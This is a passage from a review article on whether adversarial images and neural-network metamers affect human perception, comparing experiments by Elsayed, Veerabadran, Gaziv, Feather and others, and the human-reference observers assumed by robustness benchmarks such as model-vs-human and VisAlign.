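Computing an adversarial perturbation usually requires access to the internal workings of the system under attack, which nobody has for a human brain. But an image that fools several networks often fools another one too, so the researchers altered each photograph to push ten networks at once towards the wrong answer. They placed a simulated retina in front of the networks to blur the image more towards its edges, so that the perturbation couldn't depend on peripheral detail that the eye would miss. No pixel value could change by more than 32 on a scale of 0 to 255.

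A change that large could cause errors just by spoiling the picture. For comparison, the researchers also added each perturbation upside down, which keeps the amount of change the same but no longer lines it up with the photograph's edges and textures. The flipped perturbations altered the answers of two further networks on fewer than 1.5% of images, whereas the unflipped attacks succeeded 57% to 89% of the time. Most people were also less accurate with the unflipped version than with the flipped one (22 of 35 for cats and dogs, 16 of 24 for spiders and snakes, and 23 of 32 for the vegetables).

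In another condition, neither answer was right. People might see an aeroplane altered towards "dog" and have to choose between "cat" and "dog". These images had a slightly higher limit of 40 steps. If the perturbation had only made the aeroplane harder to see, people would have had no reason to prefer either answer. In all three groups of images, they chose the network's target more than half the time. The bias was significant when people answered quickly but not when they answered slowly.

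Elsayed and colleagues concluded that the images fooled people only when time was short. They had little evidence that people with more time were not fooled, just their own inspection of the images and an email survey of 13 people about one picture, a spider that people had often called a snake after a brief view.

Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), a team that included most of the same researchers, reanalysed the 2018 data in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*. They estimated that the perturbations raised errors by 4 to 9 percentage points over the flipped control (95% confidence interval). They then gave 50 people online unlimited time to tell the cats from the dogs. People made errors on 13.5% of the adversarial images and 8.9% of the control images. The 4.6-point gap is within the range for brief views, but the comparison is rough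 because the participants, the setting and the mix of images all differed. More time makes people more accurate overall, but it isn't clear that it removes the effect of perturbations this large. Veerabadran and colleagues accept that the perturbations may have caused some of the errors by covering parts of the animal that people needed to see.

### Comparing two copies of the same photograph

To avoid short views and large perturbations, Veerabadran and colleagues changed the question. They distinguish two signals in an altered photograph. The *predominant signal* is whatever shows what the photograph originally depicted, such as the shape and fur of a dog. The *subordinate signal* is whatever the perturbation adds in favour of another category. When people name a picture, the predominant signal is so strong that the subordinate one almost never changes their answer, even if it has some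 influence.

A simplified calculation with invented numbers shows how a naming task can miss the effect of a perturbation. Suppose a photograph gives the viewer 3 units of evidence for "dog" over "cat", the perturbation removes 0.1 units, and random variation in the viewer's impression has a standard deviation of 1. The perturbation then raises naming errors from 0.13% to 0.19%, a difference far too small to detect in an ordinary experiment. If a brief view cuts the original evidence to 1 unit, errors rise from 16% to 18%. If the viewer instead sees two copies of the photograph, only one of them perturbed, and must say which looks more like a cat, the original evidence for "dog" is the same in both and cancels out. The viewer then picks the perturbed copy about 53% of the time.

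The researchers ran three experiments of this last kind online, each with nearly 400 people. Two versions of one photograph stayed on the screen until the person chose one. The largest change to any pixel value was 2, 4, 8 or 16 steps. The table uses "cat" as the example, and its last column gives 95% confidence intervals.

| The two versions | Another possible reason for the choice | Choices that matched the network's |
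|---|---|---|
| A cat photograph made more cat-like for the network, and one made less so | One version might be sharper | 53–55% |
| A photograph of something else altered towards "cat", and one with the same perturbation mirrored | One version might look more distorted | 55–57% |
| A photograph of something else altered towards "cat", and one altered towards "truck" | The question is odd, so people might interpret it differently | 55–57% |

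In the third experiment, people saw the same pair of images in separate blocks of trials, with a different question in each block. They tended to choose one version as more like a cat and the other as more like a truck, so a general preference for the sharper or cleaner picture can't explain the result. A further test indicated that distortion didn't explain the choices in the second experiment either.

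The bias grew with the size of the perturbation but was detectable even at 2 steps. At that size, people in the third experiment chose the predicted version 52% of the time, while a network that wasn't used to make the images chose it 85% of the time. Some of the difference may come from people who weren't paying attention, since random answers pull the average towards 50%, but Veerabadran and colleagues attribute most of it to real differences between people and networks. They suggest, for example, that networks learn from a narrower range of images and usually learn only to classify.

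The simulated retina was not essential, since including it did not reliably increase the bias. The type of network may matter more. In a separate experiment, people chose between images made with *convolutional* networks, which apply small filters across the picture, and *self-attention* networks, which can relate distant parts of the picture directly. People more often judged the self-attention images to be closer to the target category. Those perturbations contained stronger edges, and people's preferences were weakly correlated with edge strength (0.16). Because the design of self-attention networks is based very little on the anatomy of vision, Veerabadran and colleagues conclude that people and networks probably agree because both are sensitive to the same complex regularities in natural images.

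### Can people guess a machine's label?

Another type of adversarial image, the *fooling image*, is an abstract pattern or coloured static rather than an altered photograph. A network confidently labels it as an object, such as a bagel or a robin. In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, Zhou and Firestone (2019) told people that a machine had labelled such images and asked them to guess the label. In the first experiment, people chose between the machine's label and a random one from the same set, with no time limit. They picked the machine's label 74% of the time, and 98% of participants did better than chance.

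Zhou and Firestone ran eight experiments on five sets of images, including altered digits and three-dimensional objects. In most cases they reported the share of people who beat chance, which was usually between 80% and 90%. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, objected that this measure is a poor guide to how often people agreed with the machine. With 48 images and 48 possible labels, a person needed only two matches to count as beating chance, and half of those with one match counted too. About 45% of people guessing at random would therefore count as agreeing with the machine. Dujmović and colleagues instead calculated the average agreement in each experiment.

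| What people did | Average agreement | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| Chose between the machine's label and a random one | 74% | 50% |
| Chose between the machine's first and second choices | 62% | 50% |
| Guessed the machine's label from 48 options | 10% | 2% |
| Answered "What is this?" from 48 options | 10% | 2% |
| Matched a label to one of 8 static-like images | 29% | 12.5% |
| Guessed which wrong digit the machine had chosen | 16% | 11% |
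| Guessed the label of a photograph with a small altered patch | 73% | 50% |
| Guessed the label of an altered three-dimensional object | 60% | 50% |

People agreed with the network about equally often whether they were guessing its answer or naming the image themselves. The answer options mattered much more, as Dujmović and colleagues showed in an experiment with ten of the fooling images. When the other three options were random, people agreed with the network 49.8% of the time. When the other options also fit the image, agreement fell to 28.5%, barely above the 25% expected from guessing. For example, the network labelled an image containing a glowing orange curve "volcano", and the alternatives were "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp". The network was more than 99% confident in its label with all 1,000 of its categories available.

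The choice of images mattered too. For each of ten categories, the researchers used the fooling images that a separate group had judged most and least like the category. With random answer options, people agreed with the network well above chance on the images judged most like the category and below chance on those judged least like it, although the network was equally confident about both. The researchers also made new static-like images by a standard method, and on these people's agreement with the network was at chance.

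Dujmović and colleagues deliberately chose competing options that shared visible features with the images, so neither 28.5% nor 49.8% is a neutral estimate of agreement. Their results do show that people often used a colour or shape to rule out unlikely labels, without recognising an object. Zhou and Firestone had allowed for something similar, pointing out that people can say a cloud looks *like* a dog without thinking that it looks *to be* a dog, whereas a standard classifier can only pick the best label from its list. A forced choice also prevents people from making that distinction. The two teams disagree mainly about what agreement above chance means, and the evidence favours the narrower reading, that some fooling images contain features that people also associate with the label.

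### Perturbations from adversarially trained networks

The effects so far are small or depend on giving people a short list of answers. Perturbations have much larger effects when they come from a network that has undergone *adversarial training*, in which a program repeatedly attacks the network's training images and adjusts the network to label them correctly anyway. The resulting *robust* network can still make errors, but usually only after larger changes to the image.

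Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, used such networks to alter photographs of nine kinds of animal. They limited the total size of the change rather than the change to any one pixel:

‖δ‖₂ = √(δ₁² + δ₂² + … + δₙ²) ≤ 30

Here each δ is the change to one of the image's 150,528 colour values, which run from 0 to 1. Two unrelated photographs are typically about 130 apart on this measure. A change of 30 spread evenly would alter each value by 0.077, or about 20 of 255 steps, but the limit also allows larger changes in some places if others are smaller. The researchers estimate that *random* changes of this size don't stop people from recognising objects.

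People online saw each picture for 200 milliseconds, with no masking pattern afterwards, and chose from all nine animals. When the guiding network was robust, about 90% of answers no longer matched the original animal. When the researchers aimed for a particular animal, people chose it about 60% of the time, compared with 11% by chance. Perturbations of the same size from an ordinary network had almost no effect, and blending in part of a real photograph of the target animal also had almost none. Results changed little across viewing times from 100 to 800 milliseconds, so the effect doesn't depend on extremely brief viewing, although even 800 milliseconds is much shorter than an unhurried look.

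Robust networks were still more sensitive than people, who typically needed a change about twice as large to be disrupted as much. The pictures covered only about 6° at the centre of gaze. In a larger picture, part of the perturbation would fall in the periphery and might have less effect.

A smaller study suggests that extra time doesn't always help. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) asked people to label small pictures from CIFAR-10, a common test set, that had been altered to fool a robust network, with changes limited to 8/255. They estimate that people would give the original label only about 90% of the time, and report that some of the images can mislead people however long they look.

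The same technique can also make pictures easier to recognise. Talbot, Kreiman and colleagues (2024), in *L-WISE*, altered animal photographs to increase a robust network's score for the *correct* category, and people named them more accurately. The researchers then taught beginners to identify moths, skin lesions or colon tissue, starting with easier and more strongly enhanced images. On unaltered test images, these learners beat chance by a margin 33% to 72% larger than people who trained on ordinary images. Choosing easier images probably accounts for some of the gain, but the perturbations also contained information that people could use.

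### Where robust networks and people disagree

Even if perturbations from robust networks can change what people report, the networks may not divide images into categories as people do. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*. They searched the output of an image generator for pictures that two robust networks labelled differently, each with high confidence, such as one that the first network labelled a lion and the second a race car. Sixty people then chose between the two labels with no time limit, with ten people judging each of the 1,008 images.

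Four networks each matched people's choices between 48.6% and 51.3% of the time on images made so that the network and a rival gave opposite answers. The majority view of the other nine viewers matched each person's choices 85% to 87% of the time. The networks scored low partly because of the design. A person who agreed with one network in a pair had to disagree with the other, so each pair's average had to be 50%. But one network could still have scored much higher than its rivals. In simulations where people's choices followed one network's predictions, that network scored 86% to 88%.

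Reznik and colleagues also tested 17 robust networks that they hadn't used to make the images. These networks matched an individual person's choice 67% of the time on average, while two people matched each other 81% of the time. Networks with better robustness scores did not match people's choices significantly more often.

These results are compatible with those of Gaziv and colleagues, because adversarial training constrains a network's outputs only for images close to its training photographs, and the generated pictures could lie far from them. Researchers can therefore use a robust network to find changes that sway people, even if it puts many other images in categories that people would reject. The result depends on how researchers choose the images, as it did for the fooling images. Searching for changes that push one network strongly towards a label tends to find features that people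 recognise too, while searching for images on which networks disagree finds features peculiar to the networks.

People also differ in how they respond to such images. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs*, generated handwritten digits that networks found ambiguous and collected usable answers from 246 people, who often disagreed about them. In a follow-up with 18 people, the researchers tuned a network to each person's earlier answers and made digits intended to look like, say, a 3 to one person and a 5 to another. Compared with the first set of digits, the share of trials on which a pair split between the two intended answers, in either order, rose by about 3%. Among those splits, the share in which each person gave the answer intended for them rose by about 12%. These gains are modest, but they suggest that some of the disagreement between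 people is predictable.

### Time, task and answer options

Some attacks leave people almost unaffected. In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025), six people labelled photographs covered by geometric masks and stayed above 93% correct at every level of difficulty, while several networks did much worse even at the easy level. Such masks differ from a pixel-by-pixel search for features of another category, so this result doesn't show that people would resist Gaziv and colleagues' images.

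A short view also doesn't simply make people behave like networks. *Behavioral differences between humans and machines arise early in visual processing* compared the errors that people and networks made on corrupted photographs. People saw each image for 8.3 to 267 milliseconds and had only 800 milliseconds to answer. If the differences arise early, as the study concludes, cutting out later processing won't remove them. The images weren't adversarial, but the finding weakens the idea that people resist attacks only because they have time for feedback between brain areas.

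The same perturbations can seem to fool people or not, depending on how people are tested. With a limit of 16 steps, people in the study by Veerabadran and colleagues made few errors when they named single images. But when others compared two copies of a photograph with no time limit, their choices leaned towards the network's. A claim that people are immune to adversarial images, or fooled by them, should therefore state how long people looked, what they had to judge and which answers they could give. It should also identify the network used to make the images, since images made with robust and ordinary networks had such different effects.

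## Do models ignore the same differences that people ignore?

Experiments on adversarial images test whether a change that alters a network's answer also influences people's answers. Researchers can instead check whether a change that leaves a network's internal responses the same leaves people's answers the same too. If a network responds identically to a photograph of a dog and a field of static, it ignores differences that people need to recognise the dog.

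### Making a metamer for a neural network

A neural network processes an image in stages. Each stage contains many units, and each unit calculates a number, called its *activation*, from the numbers in the stage before. To make a network's metamers, a program starts from white noise, as it does for a pooling model, and adjusts the pixels until the activations at one stage match those produced by a photograph. Unlike a pooling model, the network learned its features from examples.

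Feather and colleagues measured the mismatch as

mismatch = ‖A − A′‖ / ‖A‖

A is the list of activations for the photograph, A′ is the list for the altered noise, and the double bars give the overall size of a list. In a method called *gradient descent*, the program calculates at each step which small changes to the pixels would reduce the mismatch fastest, then makes them. The network doesn't change. Feather and colleagues ran 24,000 steps for each image.

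A toy network with two pixels and one unit shows why the results can look so strange. Suppose the unit adds the two pixel values. The photograph's pixels are 3 and 1, so its activation is 4. The noise's pixels are 0 and 2, so its activation is 2. Raising either pixel increases the activation equally, so the program raises both by 1, to 1 and 3. The activation is now 4, but the second pixel is still 2 higher than the first, as it was in the noise, whereas in the photograph it is 2 lower. The unit ignores the difference between the pixels, so matching its activation doesn't correct that difference. Real networks are far more complicated, but the more a stage ignores, the more of the noise can remain in its metamers.

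If two images produce the same activations at one stage of these networks, they also get the same final label, but their activations at earlier stages can still differ. Feather and colleagues kept an image only if its activations matched the photograph's much more closely than those of randomly paired images matched each other, and if the network gave the image and the photograph the same label.

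### Can people recognise the images?

Jenelle Feather and colleagues introduced this test in 2019 in *Metamers of neural networks reveal divergence from human perceptual systems*. People could recognise metamers from the early stages of a network but not from the deep ones. The 2023 study extended the test to many more networks, including ten vision networks with standard training. Two groups of about 20 people saw each photograph or metamer for 300 milliseconds, then a noise pattern, and clicked one of 16 icons to say what the image showed.

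For all ten networks, people were worse at recognising metamers made from later stages, and by the last stages they were close to chance. The networks labelled the metamers as reliably as the photographs. Many late-stage metamers looked like noise, and people's answers to them had no detectable pattern. By contrast, some of the fooling images in the previous section contained a colour or shape that helped people guess the network's label.

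Feather and colleagues found the same problem in hearing. They made metamers of two-second speech clips for two networks trained to recognise words. People chose the word in the middle of each clip from 793 possibilities and typed it, and they again did much worse with metamers from late stages. People also couldn't recognise late-stage metamers from four vision networks that had learned without labels, by producing similar activations for different versions of the same picture, so the problem didn't come from training with labels. Training networks to rely less on texture and more on shape made no difference.

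Other networks also recognised these images poorly. Across 219 stages of the vision networks, people tended to recognise a network's metamers when other networks did. Feather and colleagues concluded that each network has *idiosyncratic* invariances, meaning it ignores differences that both people and other networks use.

People might have idiosyncratic invariances too. If so, the unrecognisable images might reflect a property of all recognition systems rather than a fault in the networks. Feather and colleagues couldn't test this directly, because making a metamer this way requires access to a system's internal responses. Their main counterargument is that a recognition system need not be so idiosyncratic, since some changes to training and design made networks much less so. That is a good reason to think networks can improve, but it doesn't show how idiosyncratic people are.

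### What a naming test concedes

Feather and colleagues chose naming because they thought discrimination was too strict a test for networks that had mostly learned a single task. This makes the human standard much narrower, because a network passes if people give its metamers the right label, even when they can see that a dog has changed colour or turned its head. If the experimenters had asked which way the dog was facing, some of the metamers that passed might have failed.

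The test also checks only whether people ignore the changes that a network ignores, not the reverse. A program that copied every pixel would pass, because its only "metamer" would be the original photograph. A network must pass to have human-like invariances, but passing alone is weak evidence that it has them.

Failing the test is more informative than passing it. If people recognised dogs using a stage of processing that ignored exactly what the network ignores, the photograph and the metamer would produce the same response at that stage, and people would have to give both the same name. If they can't name the metamer, they must use information that the network has discarded. People's ability to notice irrelevant details can't explain the failure, because they didn't have to say whether the images looked the same. Nor did the result depend on people looking directly at the metamer and attending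 to it, since looking away or attending to something else is unlikely to make an image that resembles static easier to name.

If people can't recognise a model's metamer, the network's features aren't enough to explain how people recognise the object, but the brain may still use those features. Feather and colleagues give an example from hearing. Considerable evidence suggests that people use the average statistics of a sound over time, but speech metamers that match only those statistics are unrecognisable, so people must also use something else to understand words.

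The brain may also achieve the same result without discarding much information. It could represent what an object is and which way it faces separately, so that a person can name the object without using its pose but still report the pose if asked. Feather and colleagues suggest that networks trained on several tasks might develop such representations.

### Does robustness make metamers recognisable?

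People recognised metamers from all five adversarially trained vision networks in the main comparison more easily than metamers from standard networks. Training with random changes of the same size didn't have this effect. But people still recognised late-stage metamers from the adversarially trained networks less well than photographs, and choosing from only 16 options probably gave them higher scores than free naming would have.

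More robust networks do not necessarily have more human-like invariances. Across 26 vision networks, robustness and recognisability had a correlation of 0.73, but this came mostly from the gap between networks with and without adversarial training. In a separate set of 25 adversarially trained networks, the correlation was only 0.31 and not statistically significant.

Feather and colleagues also compared two networks that were about equally robust, though neither had adversarial training. One smoothed its activations before reducing their resolution, which prevents fine patterns from turning into false coarse ones. The other began with fixed filters modelled on V1 and added random noise to their responses during training. People recognised the first network's metamers much more often, mainly when the metamers were generated from intermediate stages.

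A network can be robust even if people can't recognise its metamers, because the two properties concern different sets of images. If adversarial changes are limited to those people can't see, a robust network gives the same label to images that look identical to people. The metamer test uses images that produce identical activations in the network, and the network passes if people give those images the same label. A network could correctly label every imperceptibly altered photograph of a dog and still produce the same activations for some patch of static as for a dog.

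Tausani, Muratore and colleagues (2025), in *Stretching Beyond the Obvious*, found another limit to the benefit of adversarial training. They searched for images that changed the activations at one stage of a network as much as possible while largely preserving the response of a unit for a category such as "cup". These images can lie much further from the original than metamers do. Twenty-five people sorted them into 12 categories. They recognised images from the adversarially trained network more easily overall, but its advantage over the standard network shrank when the search changed activations at deeper stages.

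The search didn't hold the category response perfectly constant. In one set of images from the robust network, the response fell by an average of 34%. The results therefore show how people respond to large changes to which a network is mostly, but not completely, invariant.

### Robust networks and peripheral vision

Naming is an easy test to pass, but people might be unable to tell images apart even in a discrimination test if the images are far enough from the centre of gaze. Harrington and Deza (2022) tested this with 12 people in *Finding Biological Plausibility for Adversarially Robust Features via Metameric Tasks*. They used two versions of a network, one with standard training and one with adversarial training, to make images that matched photographs at the network's second-to-last stage. Each image was about 6.7° wide.

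In one task, people kept their eyes on the centre of the screen while three images appeared one after another in the periphery, each for 100 milliseconds, and then picked the odd one out. In the other, they saw an image at the centre and then chose which of two peripheral images matched it. Trials compared either an original with a synthesised image or two synthesised images.

People could almost always tell the standard network's images from the originals, however far from the centre of gaze they appeared. With the robust network's images, performance fell as this distance increased and came close to chance slightly beyond 30°. It fell similarly for *texforms*, images made with a texture model of peripheral vision. Harrington and Deza concluded that adversarial training leads networks to discard information in a way that resembles human peripheral vision.

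The comparisons suggest that resemblance but don't test it very strictly. The standard network's images looked nothing like the originals, so losing fine detail in the periphery couldn't hide the difference. The robust images kept the rough structure of the photograph, and many other moderate distortions, such as blur, would also become harder to see further from the centre of gaze. Harrington and Deza also adjusted the texforms to be about as distorted as the robust images, which made similar results more likely. Testing copies with simpler distortions of the same strength would help show whether the robust network's distortions are special.

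The network also has no centre of gaze. It processes the whole picture the same way, so it discards the same kind of detail wherever a person would be looking. People may mistake its images for the originals when they see them 30° from the centre of gaze, but they can easily see the difference when they look straight at them. How well the network seems to match people can therefore depend on the eccentricity at which they see the images.

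Harrington and Deza suggest that peripheral vision might help make people robust at recognising objects. While learning to recognise objects, people see them both directly and from the corner of the eye, so they may learn to give the same name to many distorted versions of an object. Their experiment didn't test this idea, because it measured what adults could tell apart rather than how they had learned.

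### Searching for human metamers directly

In these experiments, a network determines the images before people judge them. *MAME* (Kamao, Ono and colleagues, 2026) instead used people's answers to adjust the images during the experiment. It started with a photograph and changed it until people could only just tell it from the original.

They still needed a network to decide which kinds of change to try. At three stages of an adversarially trained network, they measured how strongly each pair of features occurred together across a picture, regardless of position. They found the main ways these measurements varied across 1,000 photographs and chose three for each stage. Increasing or decreasing each one gave 18 directions of change.

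Eight people looked at the centre of a screen while an eye tracker checked their gaze. As in Freeman and Simoncelli's task, they said which of two images had been repeated, but here one image was the original and the other was an altered version, and all images appeared 4°, 8° or 12° from the centre of gaze. The program made the change smaller after two correct answers in a row and larger after a mistake. This procedure settles at the size of change that people detect about 71% of the time.

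The table gives the average thresholds. Each direction's unit is its standard deviation across the 1,000 photographs.

| Stage of the network | 4° from gaze | 8° | 12° |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 50.7 | 67.5 | 70.8 |
| Intermediate | 0.51 | 0.65 | 0.72 |
| Last before the labels | 0.170 | 0.170 | 0.191 |

At the first two stages, people needed a change about 40% larger at 12° than at 4°. At the last stage the rise was about 13%, and the results at no two distances differed significantly. Kamao and colleagues warn against comparing the stages by these numbers alone, because the chosen directions account for different shares of the variation at each stage. But by other measures of image difference, too, people missed larger changes when they came from the first stage. The researchers concluded that the network matches people less well at its early stages than at its late ones.

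Feather and colleagues found the worst failures at late stages instead, but they measured a different kind of disagreement. They looked for changes that people use but a network ignores, whereas Kamao and colleagues looked for changes that affect the network's responses but go unnoticed by people. An early stage that preserves nearly everything can do well on Feather and colleagues' measure and badly on Kamao and colleagues'. Kamao and colleagues suggest that part of the reason is the first stage's small filters, which respond to fine detail. Nobody saw the images closer than 4° from the centre of gaze, so people might have detected these changes more easily by looking straight at them.

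A threshold of 71% correct also means that people could still sometimes tell the images apart, so the method finds the limit of what they can detect rather than exact metamers. It covered only nine types of change, and a different network or set of photographs might have produced others. Even so, it lets researchers measure people's limits without first finding a model that has the same ones.

### Metamers that satisfy several networks

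Two other recent studies compared networks with one another and did not show their new images to people. In *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers*, Lukas, Mueller and colleagues (2025) tried to remove invariances peculiar to a single network by matching one image to several networks. Their program adjusted the image for ten steps using one network, then switched to the next, for 40,000 steps in total. Noise that one network ignores may still affect another, so matching all of them should remove more noise than matching one.

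With groups of convolutional networks, this produced recognisable metamers even from a stage about 80% of the way through each network. Groups of self-attention networks did less well. "Recognisable" here mainly means that about 25 other networks gave the right label. Feather and colleagues had found that such scores predict human recognition well, but they may not always do so. Robust self-attention networks produced images that looked natural but that other networks often mislabelled, and only an experiment could show whether people would make the same mistakes.

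An image that matches four networks must satisfy all of their constraints at once, so group metamers can be recognisable even if no single network has improved. Each network may still respond to many unrecognisable images as if they were the photograph, but the group method avoids most of them.

Ono, Yamashita and colleagues (2026) also used brain data in *Family-Constrained Metamers Reveal Symmetric and Antisymmetric Organization of Visual Encoding Models*. Using existing brain scans of eight people looking at photographs, they trained 1,280 models to predict the responses in V1 and V4 from the activations of 80 networks. They sorted the networks into 15 families with similar designs and made 9,000 images, each of which preserved the predictions of every model in one family. They checked whether the predictions of other families also stayed the same.

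Ono and colleagues scored the change in predicted response so that 0 meant no change and 1 meant the typical difference between two unrelated photographs. The average score was 0.09 for models in the family used to make an image and 0.41 for models in other families. Models of the same brain area can therefore ignore quite different changes, even after training on the same people's responses. The pattern across families stayed similar when they tested the same images on models of another person's brain (average correlation 0.87), which suggests that the pattern depends heavily on the network's design.

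Images made with the VGG family of networks preserved other families' predictions fairly well, but images made with other families often changed VGG's predictions. Some of this asymmetry may come from the method, because families contained between one and 15 networks and some images were harder to match than others. The eight people saw only the original photographs, so the results don't show whether their brains would respond to a metamer as the models predicted, or whether anyone would recognise it.

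## Which human observer do robustness benchmarks assume?

Testing people again for every new model would be slow and expensive, so researchers often collect human answers once and compare many models with them. These people, as tested in that experiment's conditions, become the benchmark's *reference observer*, the person or average of people whose judgments count as the human standard.

The assumed observer varies across five benchmarks. *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues, 2021) introduced model-vs-human, which tests whether models name distorted objects as people do. *VisAlign* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2023) let people decline to name an animal. *Do Invariances in Deep Neural Networks Align with Human Perception?* (Nanda, Majumdar and colleagues, 2023) tested whether images that a network treats as the same also look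 similar to people. *SCOOTER* (Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues, 2025) had people judge whether adversarial images look altered. *DistortBench* (Goyal, Eppa and Bannihatti Kumar, 2026) had people and vision-language models, which can answer written questions about images, identify the distortion itself.

| Benchmark | Viewing time | Gaze | Task and answer options | People | How answers were combined |
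|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model-vs-human, Geirhos and colleagues | 200 ms, then a noise pattern | Image at screen centre, 3° wide | Name the object from 16 categories | 90 in a laboratory, 4 to 10 per image set | Model compared with each person, then averaged |
| VisAlign, Lee and colleagues | No stated limit | Free | Choose one of 10 mammals, or "none, uncertain or unrecognizable" | 134 online workers per image | Share of people choosing each option |
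| Shared invariances, Nanda and colleagues | No stated limit | Free | Choose the more similar of two images, or match images to three photographs | 3 online workers per survey | Average share of matches |
| SCOOTER, Fazlija and colleagues | No stated limit, about 6 to 8 s on average | Free | Rate an image from "definitely modified" to "definitely real" on five points | 346 online, 50 to 74 per attack | Average rating |
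| DistortBench, Goyal and colleagues | No stated limit | Free | Name the distortion and its strength from four options | 3 imaging specialists | Majority vote, and average of individual scores |

In all five benchmarks, people could look straight at the image, so none of them measures what people miss in the periphery or because of crowding.

### Brief views at the centre of gaze

Geirhos and colleagues tested people in a darkened room on 17 sets of images, including sketches, silhouettes and photographs with added noise or blur. If a viewer looked at the middle of a picture, its corners were only about 2° from the centre of gaze. Participants had passed an eye test, practised on 320 trials and could earn a bonus for accuracy. They had to guess when unsure.

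Like Elsayed and colleagues, the researchers showed the images only briefly to limit feedback between brain areas. They acknowledge that people might do better with more time. The best models did well compared with people under these conditions. A self-attention network trained on 14 million images named 73.3% of the distorted images correctly, more than people did on average.

Two systems can be equally accurate but fail on different images, so the benchmark also measures *error consistency*:

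error consistency = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Error consistency measures how much a person and a model agree beyond chance, where agreeing on an image means both are right or both are wrong. Suppose each is right on 80% of the images. If their mistakes are unrelated, they should agree on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of them. If they actually agree on 76%, they exceed chance by 0.08 out of a possible 0.32, so their error consistency is 0.08/0.32 = 0.25. A score of 0 means they agree no more than chance would produce.

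The three models in the table rank differently on accuracy than on error consistency. CLIP learned from images paired with text, and Noisy Student learned from 300 million images.

| Model | Accuracy (rank out of 52) | Error consistency with people (rank out of 52) |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 70.8% (3rd) | 0.281 (1st) |
| Noisy Student | 82.9% (1st) | 0.169 (45th) |
| ResNet-50 with the strongest adversarial training | 50.1% (43rd) | 0.240 (joint 4th) |

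The adversarially trained network often failed on the same images as people, but it failed much more often than most other models. Stronger adversarial training made networks *more* vulnerable to the distortions in these tests, which no attacker had chosen.

The benchmark compares a model with each person separately and then averages the results, but it still favours models that match the average person. For accuracy, for example, it averages the squared differences between the model's score and each person's. If four people score 60%, 70%, 70% and 80%, a model does best by scoring 70%, their mean, which gives an average squared difference of 0.005. Twelve of the 17 image sets have answers from only four people each, so one unusual person can noticeably shift the target.

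Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026), in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, reanalysed the human answers by how much each distortion reduced people's accuracy. Under moderate distortion, people tended to fail on the same images and often gave the same wrong answers, but their mistakes varied more from person to person when distortion was severe. Convolutional networks' errors were more human-like than those of self-attention networks under moderate distortion, but less so under severe distortion. Vision-language models such as CLIP were the most consistently human-like, although no model agreed with people as much as people agreed with each other.

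Xu and colleagues left out the most extreme distortions, where people performed at chance, because they think such images contain too little information for recognition. That may be true of many of them, but the evidence comes from showing people small pictures for 200 milliseconds, and people might recognise some of them with a longer look.

Other recent work relies on the same observer. *Same Compression Principle, Different Geometry* (2026) compares 18 networks with the 2021 answers and about 83,000 trials from a 2018 experiment by Geirhos and colleagues, without collecting new human data. *Directional Confusions Reveal Divergent Inductive Biases Through Rate-Distortion Geometry* (2026) also uses the 2018 trials. The 2021 experiment closely followed the 2018 procedure, so using both sets of answers can't show whether the conclusions would hold for people who had longer to look.

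### Letting people decline to answer

People who must choose from 16 categories can't say that a picture is too dark to recognise. Lee and colleagues told people to name one of ten mammals only if they were certain, and otherwise to choose an eleventh option. For each image, the benchmark keeps the share of people who chose each option. It then measures how far the model's probabilities are from those shares:

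distance = √(1 − Σ√(p·q))

For each option, p is the share of people who chose it and q is the model's probability. A distance of 0 means a perfect match and 1 means no overlap. Suppose 60% of people say that a dim photograph shows a tiger and 40% decline to answer. A model with the same 60:40 split has a distance of 0. A model that gives "tiger" a probability of 1 has a distance of √(1 − √0.6), or 0.47, even if the animal is a tiger. The best combination of model and method for declining that Lee and colleagues tested had an average distance of 0.54 on such images.

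They chose 134 people per image to keep the margin of error at about 5 percentage points. Their calculation assumes that about one person in eleven chooses a given option. If people are split evenly between two options, the same formula gives a margin of nearly 9 points, and reducing it to 5 would take about 400 people. The human standard is therefore least precise for the images that divide people most.

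Only 200 of the 900 test images have labels from these online workers. Lee and colleagues assigned the answers for the other 700 themselves, including 100 adversarial images for which the correct answer is always the original animal. They assumed the perturbations would not affect people. This is plausible for slight noise, but the benchmark can't provide evidence for it.

Some of the assigned answers also depend on the rules of the task. For instance, the correct response to a drawing of an elephant is to leave it unnamed, because only photo-like images count, but most people would call it an elephant if asked what it showed. The instructions gave a similar example, a bag with a tiger pattern, and told workers to choose the eleventh option. A model that labels the bag "tiger" may therefore lose marks even if its perception of the bag matches people's.

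### Looking similar and looking unaltered

Nanda and colleagues generated their images from noise, much as Feather and colleagues made model metamers. People then chose whether each image looked more like the photograph or the starting noise, instead of naming it. They chose the photograph 99.5% of the time for a ResNet-50 with adversarial training and 5.3% of the time for one with standard training.

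This is an easy test to pass, because a badly distorted image of a dog still looks more like a dog than like static. People also had to match each image to one of three similar photographs, and for the adversarially trained network they were right 97.1% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. Neither task shows that people couldn't tell the images from the originals.

Nanda and colleagues argue that how researchers generate the images can determine whether a network seems human-like. Networks appeared more human-like when the program also favoured smooth, natural-looking images, but almost all did badly when it tried to make images look as different as possible from the photograph.

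But for these comparisons, the researchers replaced people with LPIPS, an automatic measure of how different two images look. LPIPS ranked networks in roughly the same order as people did in the main experiment, but the scores could be very different. For example, it favoured the photograph only 53.6% of the time with the adversarially trained ResNet-50. The program also used LPIPS to push images away from the photographs, so low LPIPS scores were partly a result of the test's design. People judged only images made without either of these extra goals.

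In a stricter test by Fazlija and colleagues, participants first learned about common ways of editing images, so they knew what to look for. Each then rated 50 real photographs and 50 adversarial images from −2 (definitely modified) to +2 (definitely real), for a total of 34,600 ratings.

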